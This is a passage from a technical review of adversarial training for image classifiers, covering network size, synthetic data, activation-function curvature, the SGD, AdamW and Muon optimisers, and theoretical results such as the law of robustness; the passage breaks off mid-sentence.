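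### What the leaderboard entries show

RobustBench lists several methods at two network sizes, which gives a direct estimate of the effect of size. Each row below compares two networks trained with the same method and data. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's lists for those datasets.

| Data | Added training images | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Extra photographs (2020) | 62.76% | 65.87% |
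| CIFAR-10 | 1 million synthetic (2021) | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 million synthetic (2021) | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 million synthetic (2021) | 32.06% | 34.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 million synthetic (2023) | 38.77% | 42.66% |

A WRN-70-16 has about seven times as many weights as a WRN-28-10 and scores 2.6 to 3.9 points higher. Huang, Lu and colleagues found a gain of only 1.1 points without extra data, which suggests that large networks need more images to make use of their size.

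Data has made a larger difference. On CIFAR-10, a WRN-70-16 trained without extra images has 57.14% robust accuracy, and one trained with 50 million images from a newer generator has 70.69%. Other parts of the training setup changed too, so the images may not account for the whole 13.6 points. But a WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million of the newer images has 67.31%, more than any pre-2023 WRN-70-16 on the list.

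Changing a network's shape seems to help less as training data increases. Huang, Wang and colleagues' reshaped network led by 1.6 points with TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone and by 0.6 points with 500,000 extra images. In 2023, another group redesigned the WRN-70-16 and trained it with 50 million synthetic images. Its robust accuracy was 71.07%, only 0.4 points above the standard version's.

As of early April 2026, the newest entries on both lists dated from 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 still led on CIFAR-10, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. It was trained on 500 million images, of which 300 million were distinct synthetic images. The second-place entry was the same kind of network with an extra operation added after training. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to that operation. The 2023 WRN-70-16 in the table led on CIFAR-100.

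Scaling up further would probably bring slow progress. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect synthetic images. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used. The estimate is a very long extrapolation and assumes Wide ResNets and the current training method.

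Part of the remaining error comes from attacked images that no longer clearly show the labelled object. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network misclassified, and the researchers judged that 727 had this problem, with some clearly showing a different object. Excluding the 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The team's own average accuracy would be 90.46%, assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly.

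## Adversarial training: activation functions and optimisers

Changing the activation function or the optimiser adds no weights to a network and usually little computation. One change of activation function raised robust accuracy by 9 points, and one change of optimiser lowered it by 6. But many such differences shrink or reverse with a different dataset, weight decay, learning rate or length of training.

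### Why ReLU's kink could weaken training

ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. A unit with a value of −0.05 before activation therefore contributes nothing to the gradient, so an attack that follows the gradient does not account for it, even if a tiny change to the image would switch the unit on.

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, argue that this harms adversarial training twice, because each step uses gradients both to perturb the images and to update the weights. They compared ReLU with a sharper version of Softplus:

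f(z) = (1/α)·log(1 + e^(αz)), with α = 10

Its slope is 0.38 at z = −0.05 and 0.62 at z = 0.05, while ReLU's is 0 and 1. At z = −0.5 and 0.5, its slope is 0.007 and 0.993, so the two functions differ mainly near zero.

They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs, using one-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and tested it with 200-step PGD. To isolate the effect of the gradients, they computed the network's outputs with ReLU throughout and used Softplus's slope only when computing gradients during training.

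| Gradients computed with the smooth slope | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| For the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| For the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| For both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four finished networks use ReLU, so the gains come from training and not from differences in how well the test attack works. Smoother gradients helped the weight updates more than the attack. On an adversarially trained network, they strengthened one-step PGD only slightly, lowering accuracy from 48.7% to 48.0%.

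Extra computation did little to improve robust accuracy with ReLU. Training with two attack steps instead of one raised it by only 0.6 percentage points. Doubling the number of epochs raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8, possibly because of robust overfitting.

### Smooth activation functions on ImageNet

Xie and colleagues then replaced ReLU completely, and every smooth function they tried gave higher robust accuracy. The sharper Softplus reached 38.7%. SiLU, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which closely resembles GELU, reached 42.3% robust accuracy and 69.7% clean accuracy. A ResNet-152 with ReLU reached only 39.4% robust accuracy, although it is three times as deep.

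Smooth functions also differ from ReLU in giving non-zero outputs for negative inputs. To test whether this caused the gain, Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which is smooth but outputs zero for negative inputs. It reached 40.3%, so smoothness accounts for most of the gain.

They also tested ELU, which equals z for positive inputs and α(eᶻ − 1) for negative ones. Its slope is α just below zero and 1 just above, so it has a kink unless α is 1. Raising α from 1 to 2 lowered robust accuracy from 41.1% to 33.2%. The same change lowered it by only 0.5 points with CELU, a variant that has no kink at any α. This test isolates the effect of the kink less well than the SmoothReLU test, because at α = 2 ELU is also up to twice as steep as CELU for negative inputs.

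### Smaller gains on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with one-step PGD and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU beat it by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU were significantly worse than ReLU, even though SiLU had been the best function on ImageNet. SiLU and ELU also had higher training errors than ReLU, by 4.1 and 10.6 points respectively.

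Pang and colleagues compared eight functions in a ResNet-18, using ten attack steps in training. The table gives results at the best checkpoint.

| Function | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.0005 | 82.80% | 54.30% |
| ReLU | 0.0005 | 82.52% | 53.58% |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.0005 | 82.11% | 53.25% |
| GELU | 0.0005 | 80.42% | 52.21% |
| ELU | 0.00005 | 82.17% | 52.08% |
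| CELU | 0.00005 | 81.37% | 51.37% |
| SELU | 0.00005 | 78.88% | 49.53% |
| Tanh | 0.00005 | 80.13% | 49.12% |

Softplus beats ReLU by only 0.7 points, which could be chance. ELU and CELU also differ by 0.7 points, and they are the same function at α = 1, the default that Xie and colleagues used for ELU. If Pang and colleagues used that value for both, the difference between ELU and CELU can't come from the functions themselves.

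The benefit of Softplus was smaller still in wide networks. In ordinary adversarial training, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.19% to 52.70% in a WRN-34-10 and from 53.26% to 53.64% in a WRN-34-20. With TRADES at the same budget, the changes were +0.1 and −0.2 points. Pang and colleagues conclude that smooth functions help more in networks with little capacity. Their results fit this conclusion, but Xie and colleagues found large gains in big networks on ImageNet.

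Pang and colleagues also suggest that networks trained on CIFAR-10 do better with activation functions that never give negative outputs. The evidence is weak because four of the six functions with negative outputs were also tested with a different weight decay.

*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven activation functions on CIFAR-10, each with three kinds of training attack and two learning-rate schedules. Several beat ReLU on clean or robust accuracy, but none beat it on both. The comparison adds little, however, because it ranked the functions by accuracy under FGSM, which can reverse a ranking, as it did in Benz and colleagues' tests of batch normalization.

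### Activation functions and weight decay

Pang and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.00005 for ELU, CELU, SELU and tanh, instead of the usual 0.0005, because these functions did much worse at the higher value. This makes it hard to tell how much of the difference between these four and the other functions comes from the functions themselves.

Huang, Lu and colleagues therefore chose a weight decay for each function from 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005. They found that smooth functions work well only if weight decay does not apply to the learned scale and shift in batch normalization. Even with this exemption and the best weight decay for each function, ReLU was more robust than SiLU, Softplus and GELU in most of their 100-epoch runs with TRADES. Smooth functions, especially SiLU, did better with a stronger recipe that used 400 epochs, larger batches and weight averaging.

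A likely reason is that weight decay on the learned scale makes the inputs to the activation function smaller. Halving the input to ReLU only halves the output, but SiLU becomes almost linear when its inputs are small. It turns inputs of 2 and −2 into 1.76 and −0.24, but inputs of 0.1 and −0.1 into 0.052 and −0.048. A network of nearly linear units can represent a much smaller range of functions. ELU and tanh are also nearly linear close to zero, which may be why they needed weaker weight decay.

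### Curvature and robust overfitting

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found that the sharpness of the bend matters as well as its smoothness. They define a function's curvature as its largest second derivative, which measures how quickly its slope changes. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = w₂·σ(W₁x), the second derivatives of the output with respect to the input are

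W₁ᵀ diag(σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) W₁

where σ″ is the second derivative of the activation function σ, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With the weights held fixed, a lower σ″ gives a smoother response to the input. In training the weights also change, so this does not guarantee a more robust network.

The ResNet-18 networks were trained for 200 epochs with the same schedule that Rice and colleagues used, and tested with 20-step PGD at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The LiSHT activation function is z·tanh(z).

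| Function | Curvature | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy, best / last checkpoint | CIFAR-100 robust accuracy, best / last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | kink | 51.06% / 49.25% | 25.91% / 18.81% |
| LiSHT | 2.0 | 50.31% / 47.21% | 22.48% / 18.62% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 50.15% / 49.31% | 26.33% / 21.56% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 49.41% / 48.91% | 25.82% / 24.29% |

SiLU greatly reduced robust overfitting. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy fell by 1.5 points after the peak, compared with 7.1 points for ReLU. But the two peaks were almost equal, so switching to SiLU does not improve robust accuracy if training stops early. On CIFAR-10, ReLU had higher robust accuracy at both checkpoints.

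Low curvature seems to reduce overfitting mainly by making the training images harder to fit. Singla and colleagues showed this with z/(1 + e^(−βz)), a version of SiLU whose curvature, β/2, can be adjusted. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at the end of training.

| β | Curvature | Robust accuracy on training images | Robust accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.00% | 45.24% |
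| 1 | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.65% | 49.60% |
| 4 | 2 | 83.00% | 49.92% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.20% | 50.63% |

The network with the smallest gap between training and test accuracy was the least robust on test images. The network with β = 10 was the most robust, although its gap was nearly 39 points. Its best checkpoint was also 0.3 points more robust than the best ReLU checkpoint.

An activation function can reduce overfitting without being smooth. Leaky ReLU has a kink at zero that becomes gentler as the slope for negative inputs rises towards 1. Raising this slope from 0 to 0.5 cut the gap between training and test robust accuracy from 33 points to 4, while test robust accuracy fell by less than a point.

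Low-curvature activation functions may be less useful in wide networks. In Singla and colleagues' tests of Wide ResNets, SiLU at width 4 matched ReLU at width 15, but at large widths the two had about the same robust error.

### How much curvature works best

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, tested a much wider range of curvatures. They used three families of smooth functions, each with an adjustable sharpness α. The curvature is α/4 for Softplus, α/2 for SiLU and α for the third family. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for every whole number α from 1 to 50 in each family, and tested the networks with AutoAttack at 8/255.

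The three families gave different robust accuracies at the same α but nearly the same robust accuracy at the same curvature, as long as the curvature was below 15. Robust accuracy peaked at curvatures between 4 and 10. Yu and colleagues found the same range with two other forms of adversarial training, in a WRN-28-10 and on CIFAR-100. They trained each network only once, but the pattern appears across many neighbouring settings, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

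This helps explain the mixed results on CIFAR-10. The standard versions of Softplus, SiLU and GELU have curvatures of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, all well below the best range. Xie and colleagues' sharper Softplus is closer, at 2.5, and Singla and colleagues' best function is within the range, at 5. The same range may not apply to ImageNet, where SiLU, with a curvature of 0.5, beat the sharper Softplus by 3.6 points.

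The best range of curvature may also depend on weight decay. The function z/(1 + e^(−βz)) equals SiLU(βz)/β. If batch normalization comes just before SiLU, its learned scale and shift can multiply the input by β, and the next layer can divide by β, so a network with ordinary SiLU can compute exactly what one with a sharper version computes. Changing the curvature would then affect only which solution training finds, and weight decay on the learned scale would favour gentler bends. Repeating the curvature sweep with and without that weight decay would test this.

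Yu and colleagues explain the peak through the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, which the activation function's second derivative directly affects. They found that the typical second derivative of the loss with respect to a single weight was lowest in the same range, 4 to 10. This is a correlation, and Kamath and colleagues' counterexample in standard training shows that a flatter loss does not always mean a more robust network.

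### SGD, Adam and AdamW

Pang and colleagues also compared optimisers on a ResNet-18, using the best checkpoint. Nesterov momentum is a variant of SGD that computes each step using the gradient at a point further along the current direction.

| Optimiser | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| SGD with Nesterov momentum | 82.83% | 53.78% | 48.22% |
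| Adam | 83.20% | 48.87% | 44.04% |
| AdamW | 81.68% | 46.58% | 42.39% |

Models trained with Adam had slightly higher clean accuracy than those trained with SGD with momentum, but their accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.5 points lower. The SGD variants performed almost equally. Pang and colleagues limit their conclusion about Adam and AdamW to schedules with sudden learning-rate drops.

Weak weight decay may explain part of AdamW's deficit. SGD started at a learning rate of 0.1, and Adam and AdamW at 0.0001. At the lower rate and the study's default setting, weight decay in AdamW would have shrunk the weights by only about 0.2% over the 100 epochs before the first learning rate drop, compared with about 2% per epoch in SGD even without momentum. For a WRN-34-10 trained with SGD, cutting weight decay to a fifth of the default lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by almost 6 points, about as much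 as AdamW's deficit.

Researchers would need to tune weight decay separately for AdamW to find out how much of the deficit comes from the optimiser itself. Weight decay is unlikely to explain all of SGD's advantage in general, because Ma and colleagues found that SGD had an advantage in standard training without weight decay, after they tuned the learning rate for each optimiser.

### How Muon orthogonalises its updates

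Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced the optimiser Muon in 2024. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and rescales the update as a whole, whereas Adam rescales the update to each weight separately.

Muon first adds up past gradients into a momentum matrix M, as SGD with momentum does. M can be written as PΣVᵀ, where the columns of P are at right angles to each other, as are the columns of V. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly M acts in each direction. Muon replaces all non-zero singular values with 1, giving the update U = PVᵀ. If M has singular values of 3 and 1, SGD's update is three times as strong in one direction as in the other, but Muon's is equally strong in both.

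Computing P and V exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates U. It divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then repeats the calculation

X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

Each repetition turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³, which moves it towards 1. In the example, the singular values 3 and 1 become 0.95 and 0.32 after the division, and 1.00 and 0.997 after five repetitions. Muon then updates the weights W with learning rate η and weight decay λ:

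W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηU

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, use this formula to show that a layer's largest singular value cannot exceed about 1/λ unless it starts higher. Each step adds at most about η to the value, while weight decay shrinks it in proportion to its size.

This limit is too loose to explain robustness. At λ = 0.0005 it is about 2,000, but the largest singular values that Yan and colleagues measured were between about 1 and 55. On PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, training with AdamW gave the lowest of these values but also the least robust network of the three optimisers. The ratio of a layer's largest to smallest singular value matched robustness better on that network. It stayed near 5 with Muon and was similar with SGD, but rose to about 50 with AdamW. Because the comparison covers only three optimisers, it is only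 weak evidence that this ratio explains robustness.

### Muon compared with SGD and AdamW

Yan and colleagues trained five architectures on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold after one third of the run and again after two thirds. ViT-B and ViT-L are vision transformers with 86 million and 303 million weights. The table gives robust accuracy under APGD, the version of PGD used in AutoAttack, after training against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255.

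| Network | SGD, best / last checkpoint | AdamW, best / last checkpoint | Muon, best / last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.81% / 41.73% | 39.64% / 38.63% | 43.86% / 43.68% |
| WRN-34-10 | 44.11% / 37.23% | 42.47% / 41.38% | 46.71% / 43.81% |
| WRN-34-20 | 41.12% / 39.17% | 42.59% / 40.91% | 46.58% / 46.76% |
| ViT-B | 30.97% / 26.15% | 12.12% / 12.93% | 30.36% / 19.93% |
| ViT-L | 34.26% / 25.61% | 12.85% / 6.13% | 31.79% / 23.03% |

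On PreActResNet-18, the better choice between SGD and Muon depends on whether the designer keeps the best checkpoint or the last. SGD leads by 1.95 points at the best checkpoint, but it then loses 4.08 points while Muon loses only 0.18, so Muon leads by 1.95 points at the last. The order also reverses under 100-step PGD, where SGD leads by 1.0 point at the best checkpoint and Muon by 1.3 points at the last.

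Muon also led early in training on this network, reaching about 40% robust accuracy by epochs 10 to 15, when SGD was still between 25% and 35%.

Muon does not always prevent robust overfitting. A ViT-B trained with Muon lost more than 10 points of robust accuracy after its peak, twice as much as one trained with SGD. When Yan and colleagues used Muon to train a WRN-34-20 against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, its accuracy under ℓ1 attacks fell from 47.68% at the best checkpoint to 11.10% at the last.

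Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) avoided most of this decline. At each step it moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the original weights using the gradient computed there. After ℓ∞ training with SAM, robust accuracy at the best and last checkpoints was 46.08% and 46.20% on WRN-34-10, and 28.08% and 28.52% on ViT-B. On both networks, Muon had higher robust accuracy at the best checkpoint and SAM at the last. SAM needs an extra gradient computation per step, but because the attacks take most of the training time, one WRN-34-10 run took only about 12% longer than with Muon.

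### Whether the learning rates were fair

Yan and colleagues report one initial learning rate, 1.0, for all convolutional networks and do not describe a separate search for each optimiser. A rate of 1.0 is ten times the usual rate for SGD and 10,000 times the rate that Pang and colleagues used for AdamW. Since Adam's steps are roughly as large as the learning rate, AdamW at 1.0 could change each weight by about 1 per step.

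With AdamW, PreActResNet-18 reached only 65.18% clean accuracy at its best checkpoint, compared with 81.68% for Pang and colleagues' similar network, which suggests that AdamW was badly tuned. On the vision transformers, where the usual initial learning rate was 0.001, clean accuracy with AdamW was below 20% after ℓ∞ training. Yan and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.00005 for ViT-L, but this did not solve the problem. These results therefore do not show how robust models trained with a well-tuned AdamW would be.

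SGD also seems to have done worse than it could have in Yan and colleagues' experiments. Its robust accuracy fell as the convolutional networks grew, whereas other studies usually find that larger networks are more robust. Pang and colleagues' WRN-34-10, trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.1, reached 52.19% under AutoAttack, while Muon's best result on the same architecture was 46.71%. Rice and colleagues found that raising the initial learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered peak robust accuracy by several points, so Muon's lead over SGD on this architecture may only mean that Muon tolerates a high learning rate better.

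Yan and colleagues also list AutoAttack results for WRN-34-10, but these are identical to the APGD results for all three optimisers, so they should not count as an independent test.

On ImageNet, Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 against both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, starting SGD at a learning rate of 1.0 and Muon and AdamW at 0.0001. They tested it on 2,000 images. At the best checkpoint, the model classified 20.17% of images correctly under every attack when trained with SGD, 16.21% with Muon and 2.49% with AdamW. By the last checkpoint, this accuracy had fallen to 7.76% with SGD and 2.50% with Muon, but had risen to 6.35% with AdamW. SGD did best at both checkpoints, but Yan and colleagues do not treat the result as conclusive, because Muon may need more tuning at this scale.

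## What proofs show about width, depth and step size

Experiments like the Muon comparison cannot always separate the effect of one setting from poor tuning of another. Proofs avoid this problem by using models simple enough to state every condition, but those conditions rarely hold in practice.

### The law of robustness

In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved that a model needs far more parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly than just to fit them. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope that the model's output reaches anywhere. For p parameters and n training examples with d input values each, their law of robustness is roughly

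Lipschitz constant ≥ τ·√(nd/p)

Here τ is the noise level minus the model's average squared error on the training labels. The formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) lists three conditions. The labels must contain some noise. The model's output must change smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters cannot be extremely large. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a limited slope has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

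The factor d comes from isoperimetry. On isoperimetric inputs, a function with Lipschitz constant K typically varies by only about K/√d, so it can hardly fit random noise in the labels. The chance that one fixed function fits the noise in n labels is roughly exp(−τ²nd/K²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about τ²nd/K². Solving for K gives the law's lower bound of about τ√(nd/p).

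CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. The table gives the minimum slope for τ = 1 and inputs scaled to a length of about 1. A τ of 1 would require completely random labels of +1 and −1.

| Parameters | Example | Minimum slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | One per training image | 55 |
| 0.6 million | WRN-40-1 | 16 |
| 36.5 million | WRN-28-10 | 2.1 |
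| 154 million | One per value in the training set | 1 |

The law is much weaker for CIFAR-10 because the dataset's labels are mostly correct. If one label in 200 were wrong, τ could be at most about 0.02, and the minimum slope for a WRN-28-10 would be 0.04. Random inputs of length 1 are typically about 1.4 apart, so a score that goes from −1 to +1 between two of them needs a slope of about 1.4. The minimum is therefore too loose to explain measured robustness, like the limit on Muon's singular values. The minimum would matter more in adversarial training if Dong and colleagues are right that attacked images often have wrong labels.

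It is also unclear whether photographs satisfy isoperimetry. Without that condition, *A Law of Robustness Beyond Isoperimetry* proves a minimum proportional to √(n/p). This minimum is only about 0.04 for a WRN-28-10, even with random labels. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) replaces isoperimetry with a weaker condition, but proves the original rate only for models whose capacity is not too large relative to the number of examples.

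### Why a large network need not be robust

The law sets only a minimum slope, so a large network can still have a much steeper one. A large network can compute any function that a smaller version of it can, including a fragile one, by setting the extra weights to zero. The minimum also does not depend on the training method, so it cannot explain the large gain in robust accuracy from adversarial training.

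The Lipschitz constant is also a poor measure of robustness for classifiers, because scaling down all of a network's scores lowers the constant without changing any prediction. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. It proves that if a classifier fits noisy labels, this distance has an upper limit that grows roughly as √(p/(nd)). A large average distance therefore requires about nd parameters, as in the original law.

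They also trained fully connected networks with 128 to 2,048 units per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they fitted at least 99% of the training images. For each image, they increased the size of the attack until the prediction changed. The average size needed grew with width, as it did for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. This agrees with the slightly higher LIGS that Benz and colleagues found in wider networks. However, the fully connected networks classified only about 50% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the average includes images that were misclassified before the attack.

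Von Berg and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Simone Bombari and colleagues that having enough parameters is sufficient for robustness in networks whose weights barely move during training. The same work shows that it is not sufficient in a random-features model, where only the last layer is trained.

Shmalo (2026) proves in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* that a ReLU network with one hidden layer of m units that fits n training examples with noisy labels has a slope of at least about √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. Quadrupling the width therefore halves this lower bound. A smooth fit needs roughly one unit per training example, and Shmalo constructs such a fit with 2n units for well-separated, high-dimensional data.

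This result allows weights of any size. Each ReLU unit adds a kink to the output, and if the output's slope never exceeds K, the slope can change by at most 2K at a kink, however large the weights are. The argument does not extend to smooth activation functions. Bubeck and Sellke showed that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate the law, so deeper networks need the limit on weight size. Weight decay makes that limit a more realistic assumption.

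### From smoothness to robust generalisation

The law describes how smoothly a network can fit its training data, whereas robust accuracy is measured on new images. *Does Order Matter* connects the two through the robust loss, the average squared error under the worst allowed change to each input. Let σ² be the noise level, R the ordinary training loss, K the Lipschitz constant and ε an ℓ2 budget. The robust loss on new data is at least σ², because no model can predict noise, while the robust loss on the training data is at most (√R + Kε)². The gap between them is therefore at least

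σ² − (√R + Kε)²

With σ² = 0.1, K = 1, ε = 0.1 and a perfect fit, the training loss under attack is at most 0.01 and the gap is at least 0.09. This is consistent with robust overfitting. A steeper network can remove the lower limit on the gap, but only because its training loss under attack may then be high too.

The paper then derives a minimum steepness for networks that fit the noise. Over all functions with a limited slope, this minimum grows with n^(1/d). The growth is negligible for images. With d = 3,072, n^(1/d) rises only from 1.004 for 50,000 images to 1.006 for 300 million. In experiments, however, extra data greatly improves robust accuracy.

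For functions with a low robust loss, the paper's minimum also depends on the perturbation budget. But for CIFAR-10 this minimum is positive only if τ exceeds about 0.996, even ignoring constants, which would require almost completely random labels. Neither version of the minimum includes the number of parameters, so neither shows whether a wider network would generalise better under attack.

### Average sensitivity in wide and deep networks

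In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied random input changes instead of worst-case ones. They measured how much the output changes, to a first approximation, when the input moves to a random point within an ℓ2 distance ε. They call this "perturbation stability", but "average sensitivity" is a clearer term because higher values mean lower robustness, unlike in Wu and colleagues' measure of the same name.

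The results distinguish over-parameterised networks, which have many more parameters than training examples, from under-parameterised networks, which do not. They also distinguish lazy training, in which the weights stay close to their random starting values, from non-lazy training, in which the weights move far from those values.

Zhu and colleagues derived upper bounds on average sensitivity divided by ε for lazy training of fully connected ReLU networks. The networks have H layers, m units per hidden layer, d inputs and o outputs. He and LeCun initialisation are two common ways of choosing random starting weights.

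| Initialisation | Variance of hidden weights | Upper bound, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| He | 2/m | √(H³m/d)·e^(−m/H³) + √(o/d) |
| LeCun | 1/m | The same, multiplied by 0.71^(H−2) |

Zhu and colleagues' bound rises with width m until m = H³/2, where H is depth, then falls and levels off. For a ten-layer network on MNIST with He initialisation, it is 4.6 at 16 units per layer, 15.4 at 500, 0.65 at 5,000 and 0.11 at 16,384. They describe the turning point as the change from the under-parameterised to the over-parameterised regime, but in the formula it depends on depth, not on the number of training examples. Wu and colleagues' Lipschitz bound, by contrast, keeps growing with width.

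The effect of depth depends on the starting weights. ReLU removes about half of the signal's energy at each layer. He initialisation compensates for this loss, and the bound grows with depth unless the network is very wide. LeCun initialisation does not compensate for it, so each extra layer reduces the bound by about 29%, and eight extra layers reduce it to a sixteenth of its value. Each extra layer also shrinks the network's scores at the start of training, so the lower sensitivity does not necessarily make a prediction harder to change. Zhu and colleagues note that the shrinking signal also makes deep networks difficult to train.

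In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 16,384 units per layer, average sensitivity first rose and then fell with width. Sensitivity rose with depth under He initialisation and fell under LeCun initialisation, as the bounds suggest.

For non-lazy training, they proved only that width helps in two-layer networks early in training, when low sensitivity may also reflect how little the network has learned. The proof requires very small starting weights and many more hidden units than the square of the number of examples, which would be more than 2.5 billion units for CIFAR-10.

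Practical networks are generally not lazy, and attackers do not choose changes at random. The result for He initialisation agrees with Galloway and colleagues' finding that VGG networks became less robust as depth increased from 8 to 13 layers. It conflicts with their finding that MNIST networks became more robust with depth, and with the gains from depth in adversarial training. However, the proof does not cover adversarial training, and a higher upper bound does not mean that the true sensitivity is higher.

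### Step size in linear adversarial training

The bounds on width and depth do not involve the learning rate. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, studied its effect on a linear classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The worst attack can be computed exactly here, so the training loss is

Σ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ + ε‖w‖₁))

If some linear classifier gets every training example right under every allowed change, gradient descent on the full dataset with any constant step size converges in direction to the robust maximum-margin solution. This is the weight vector of ℓ2 length 1 that maximises the smallest value of yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁ over the training examples. An earlier proof from 2020 needed step sizes on the order of e^(−√d), where d is the input dimension, or roughly 10⁻²⁴ for a CIFAR-10 image.

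One of their examples has two training inputs, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both labelled +1, and a perturbation budget of 0.25. Standard training converges to the direction (0.89, 0.45), which withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.42. Adversarial training converges to (1, 0), which withstands changes of up to 0.5.

The distance to the final direction shrinks at a rate of ln ln t / ln t, where t is the number of steps. Feng and Paudice use the same example to show that this rate cannot be improved in general. The formula gives about 0.28 after 1,000 steps, 0.19 after a million and 0.12 after a trillion, so training in practice would stop well before reaching this limiting direction.

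In this model, the step size does not affect the final direction. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, however, a higher initial learning rate lowered the best robust accuracy. These results are compatible because the proof describes a linear model trained indefinitely, whereas the experiments trained deep networks for a finite time. The proof also assumes that the model fits every attacked training example, which none of the networks in Singla and colleagues' curvature tests did. Nor does the proof apply with weight decay, because it relies on the weights growing without limit.

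Large steps can speed up standard training of a linear classifier. The loss may fluctuate at first but eventually falls steadily, and with a suitable step size it falls at a rate of about 1/T² over T steps. Feng and Paudice prove that adversarial training has no such general guarantee. For any sufficiently large T, they construct a dataset on which the loss after T steps stays above a fixed positive value, whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss rises again infinitely often.

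The dataset has one example, with one large input value and many smaller than the attacker's budget. The ideal weights on the small values are zero, but gradient descent keeps stepping past zero, and together these errors outweigh the progress on the large value. This is an extreme case, since even T = 100 would require about 1.6 billion input values. On any fixed dataset that meets the separability assumption, the loss still goes to zero at a rate of about 1/t, ignoring logarithms.

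### Sharpness in adversarial training

Feng and Paudice also tracked sharpness while training a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. They used full-batch gradient descent with a constant step size η and a squared-error loss. In standard training, sharpness usually rose to about 2/η and then oscillated around that value. In adversarial training, it rose at first, then oscillated with a long downward trend and ended well below 2/η.

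The changing training images alone do not seem to be the cause. When Feng and Paudice perturbed the images randomly at each step instead of attacking them, sharpness behaved as it does in standard training.

A small model suggests how an attack can have this effect. It has two trained parameters, x and y, and predicts (x + z)y from an input z. The original input is z = 0, the correct output is 0, and the attacker can change z by up to ε. Without an attack, the prediction is correct whenever x or y is zero. From the starting points studied, gradient descent with step size η ends with x = 0 and a sharpness close to 2/η. With an attack, the prediction is correct for every allowed z only if y = 0. The sharpness is then (|x| + ε)², and training ends with a small x, so the sharpness is at most of the order of η + ε². With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the sharpness is about 200 without the attack and at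 most of the order of 0.02 with it.

These results suggest that Zimmer and Karame's explanation for standard training may not apply to adversarial training. If sharpness falls far below the cap of 2/η set by the learning rate, that cap cannot explain how the learning rate affects robustness. However, practical adversarial training uses small batches, learning-rate drops and usually a cross-entropy loss, any of which could change how sharpness develops.

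### How slowly a two-neuron network reaches its best margin

In standard training, gradient descent can also move towards a robust solution, but perhaps too slowly to reach it in practice. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove this for a network with two ReLU units:

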